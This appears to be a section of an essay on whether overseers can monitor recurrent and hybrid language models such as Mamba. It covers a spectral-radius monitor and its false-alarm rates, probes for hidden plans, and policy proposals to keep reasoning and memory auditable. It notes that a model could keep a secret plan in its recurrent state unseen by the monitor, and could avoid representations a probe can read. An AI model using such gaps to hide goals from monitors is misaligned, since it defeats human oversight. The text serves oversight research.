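*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) is a monitor for recurrent models, designed to detect inputs that make a Mamba model lose its memory while its output still looks normal. It estimates the spectral radius of each update, which in Mamba is the forget factor of the slowest-fading entry in the state. If even that entry is fading quickly, the layer is losing everything it has stored.

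One classifier detects attacks by combining measurements from all 24 layers of Mamba-130M. It reached an F1 score of 0.961 on 500 prompts, half of them attacks. F1 combines the share of attacks the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The score fell to 0.842 against attackers who knew how the classifier worked. An earlier version that measured only one layer gave false alarms on roughly 70 percent of ordinary prompts, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

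The full monitor still flagged 6 percent of ordinary prompts. On a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day, that would mean 60,000 false alarms. The monitor's theoretical guarantee assumes that every attack that seriously damages memory lowers the spectral radius. Bonetto supports this assumption with experiments but doesn't prove it.

Some of those experiments are hard to interpret. Capping the spectral radius at 0.99 in a single layer reduced accuracy on 100 test items from 100 percent to 2 percent, even though Bonetto reports an average radius of about 0.98 for ordinary prompts. The cap may therefore disrupt the layer in some way other than shortening its memory.

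Even a perfect version of this monitor would not detect hidden goals, because it measures how fast the state fades, not what the state contains. If a model preserved a secret plan in its state, the monitor would classify its memory as healthy and raise no alarm.

Detecting a plan requires a tool that reads the state's contents, such as a probe or a lens. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about such tools. It studies models that replace written reasoning with a small number of internal states, and finds that how well they can be monitored depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written. This helps developers, who have that access, more than outsiders, who see only the text.

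Developers might also train models to be easier to read. In one small experiment, transformers moved around a grid without being given their position, and a linear probe could identify the position about 71 percent of the time. Training the models to predict further ahead raised this to about 95 percent. The experiment did not test recurrent models, and its author says it has no bearing on deception or hidden goals. Tracking position helps a model with the grid task, but a deceptive model may have an incentive to avoid representing its deception in a form that a probe can find.

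### Preserving oversight

Proposals for dealing with these architectures range from banning them to publishing more about them. *Testing which LLM architectures can do hidden serial reasoning*, the post that introduced the hidden-calculation task for Mamba, suggested banning designs that allow complex hidden planning before anyone depended on them. It is too late to do this for recurrent layers in general, since K3, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3.5 all use them. A ban could still cover designs that feed the output of a model's top layer back into its bottom layer without producing text.

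The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, takes a softer position. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, all else equal, to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. But all else is seldom equal. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, for example, the hybrid was cheaper and faster to run than a model with attention throughout, and it also scored better. A developer could also argue that K3 still needs written reasoning for long sequences of steps, because its recurrent layers add only moderately to the reasoning it can do without writing.

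Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider the effect on monitoring before they adopt a new architecture, and to explain their decision in the system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. They are mainly concerned about models that reason at length in internal vectors. They also warn against protecting written reasoning above all else, because other training methods might make models safer even if they make the reasoning somewhat less informative.

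The UK government's AI Security Institute pays more attention to memory. For its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and considered how overseers might lose the evidence they now use. In a summary of the report, Taylor notes that current AI systems store memories and communicate in text, but that future ones might store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. The summary recommends keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keeping logs good enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. According to the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the experts disagreed about whether models that reason internally will replace those that reason in text.

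Redwood's approach is to make developers disclose what they are building. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to do three things:

- Report how much unseen reasoning and communication their architectures allow, with outside verification.
- Share evidence about how well monitoring works, and let third parties examine it and run their own tests.
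- Publish a policy on how they will trade performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover both internal prototypes and released models that were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outsiders could verify the reports without seeing the design by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements.

Redwood suggests opaque serial depth as the main measure of unseen reasoning, but acknowledges that this measure can miss communication between agents. Sharing part of an attention cache may transfer a lot of information while adding very little depth, and so may sharing a saved recurrent state. Redwood therefore also proposes asking whether agents communicate through internal activity, store shared memories in that form, or receive parts of one another's caches. Saved recurrent states would fall under the question about memories,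 although the proposal does not mention them specifically.

Developers could keep most of the savings from reusing states and still allow investigations if they stored each state with the tokens that produced it. The tokens would add little storage, since a million of them take about 4 megabytes at four bytes each, while K3's recurrent state takes about 430 megabytes across eight GPUs. The agent could load the state without rereading the tokens, and an investigator could later rebuild the state from the tokens and check that it matched the saved one. If agents passed states to each other, the record would also need to include the sender's log and the version of each model. The record would not help a live monitor until someone had a reliable way to read the state.
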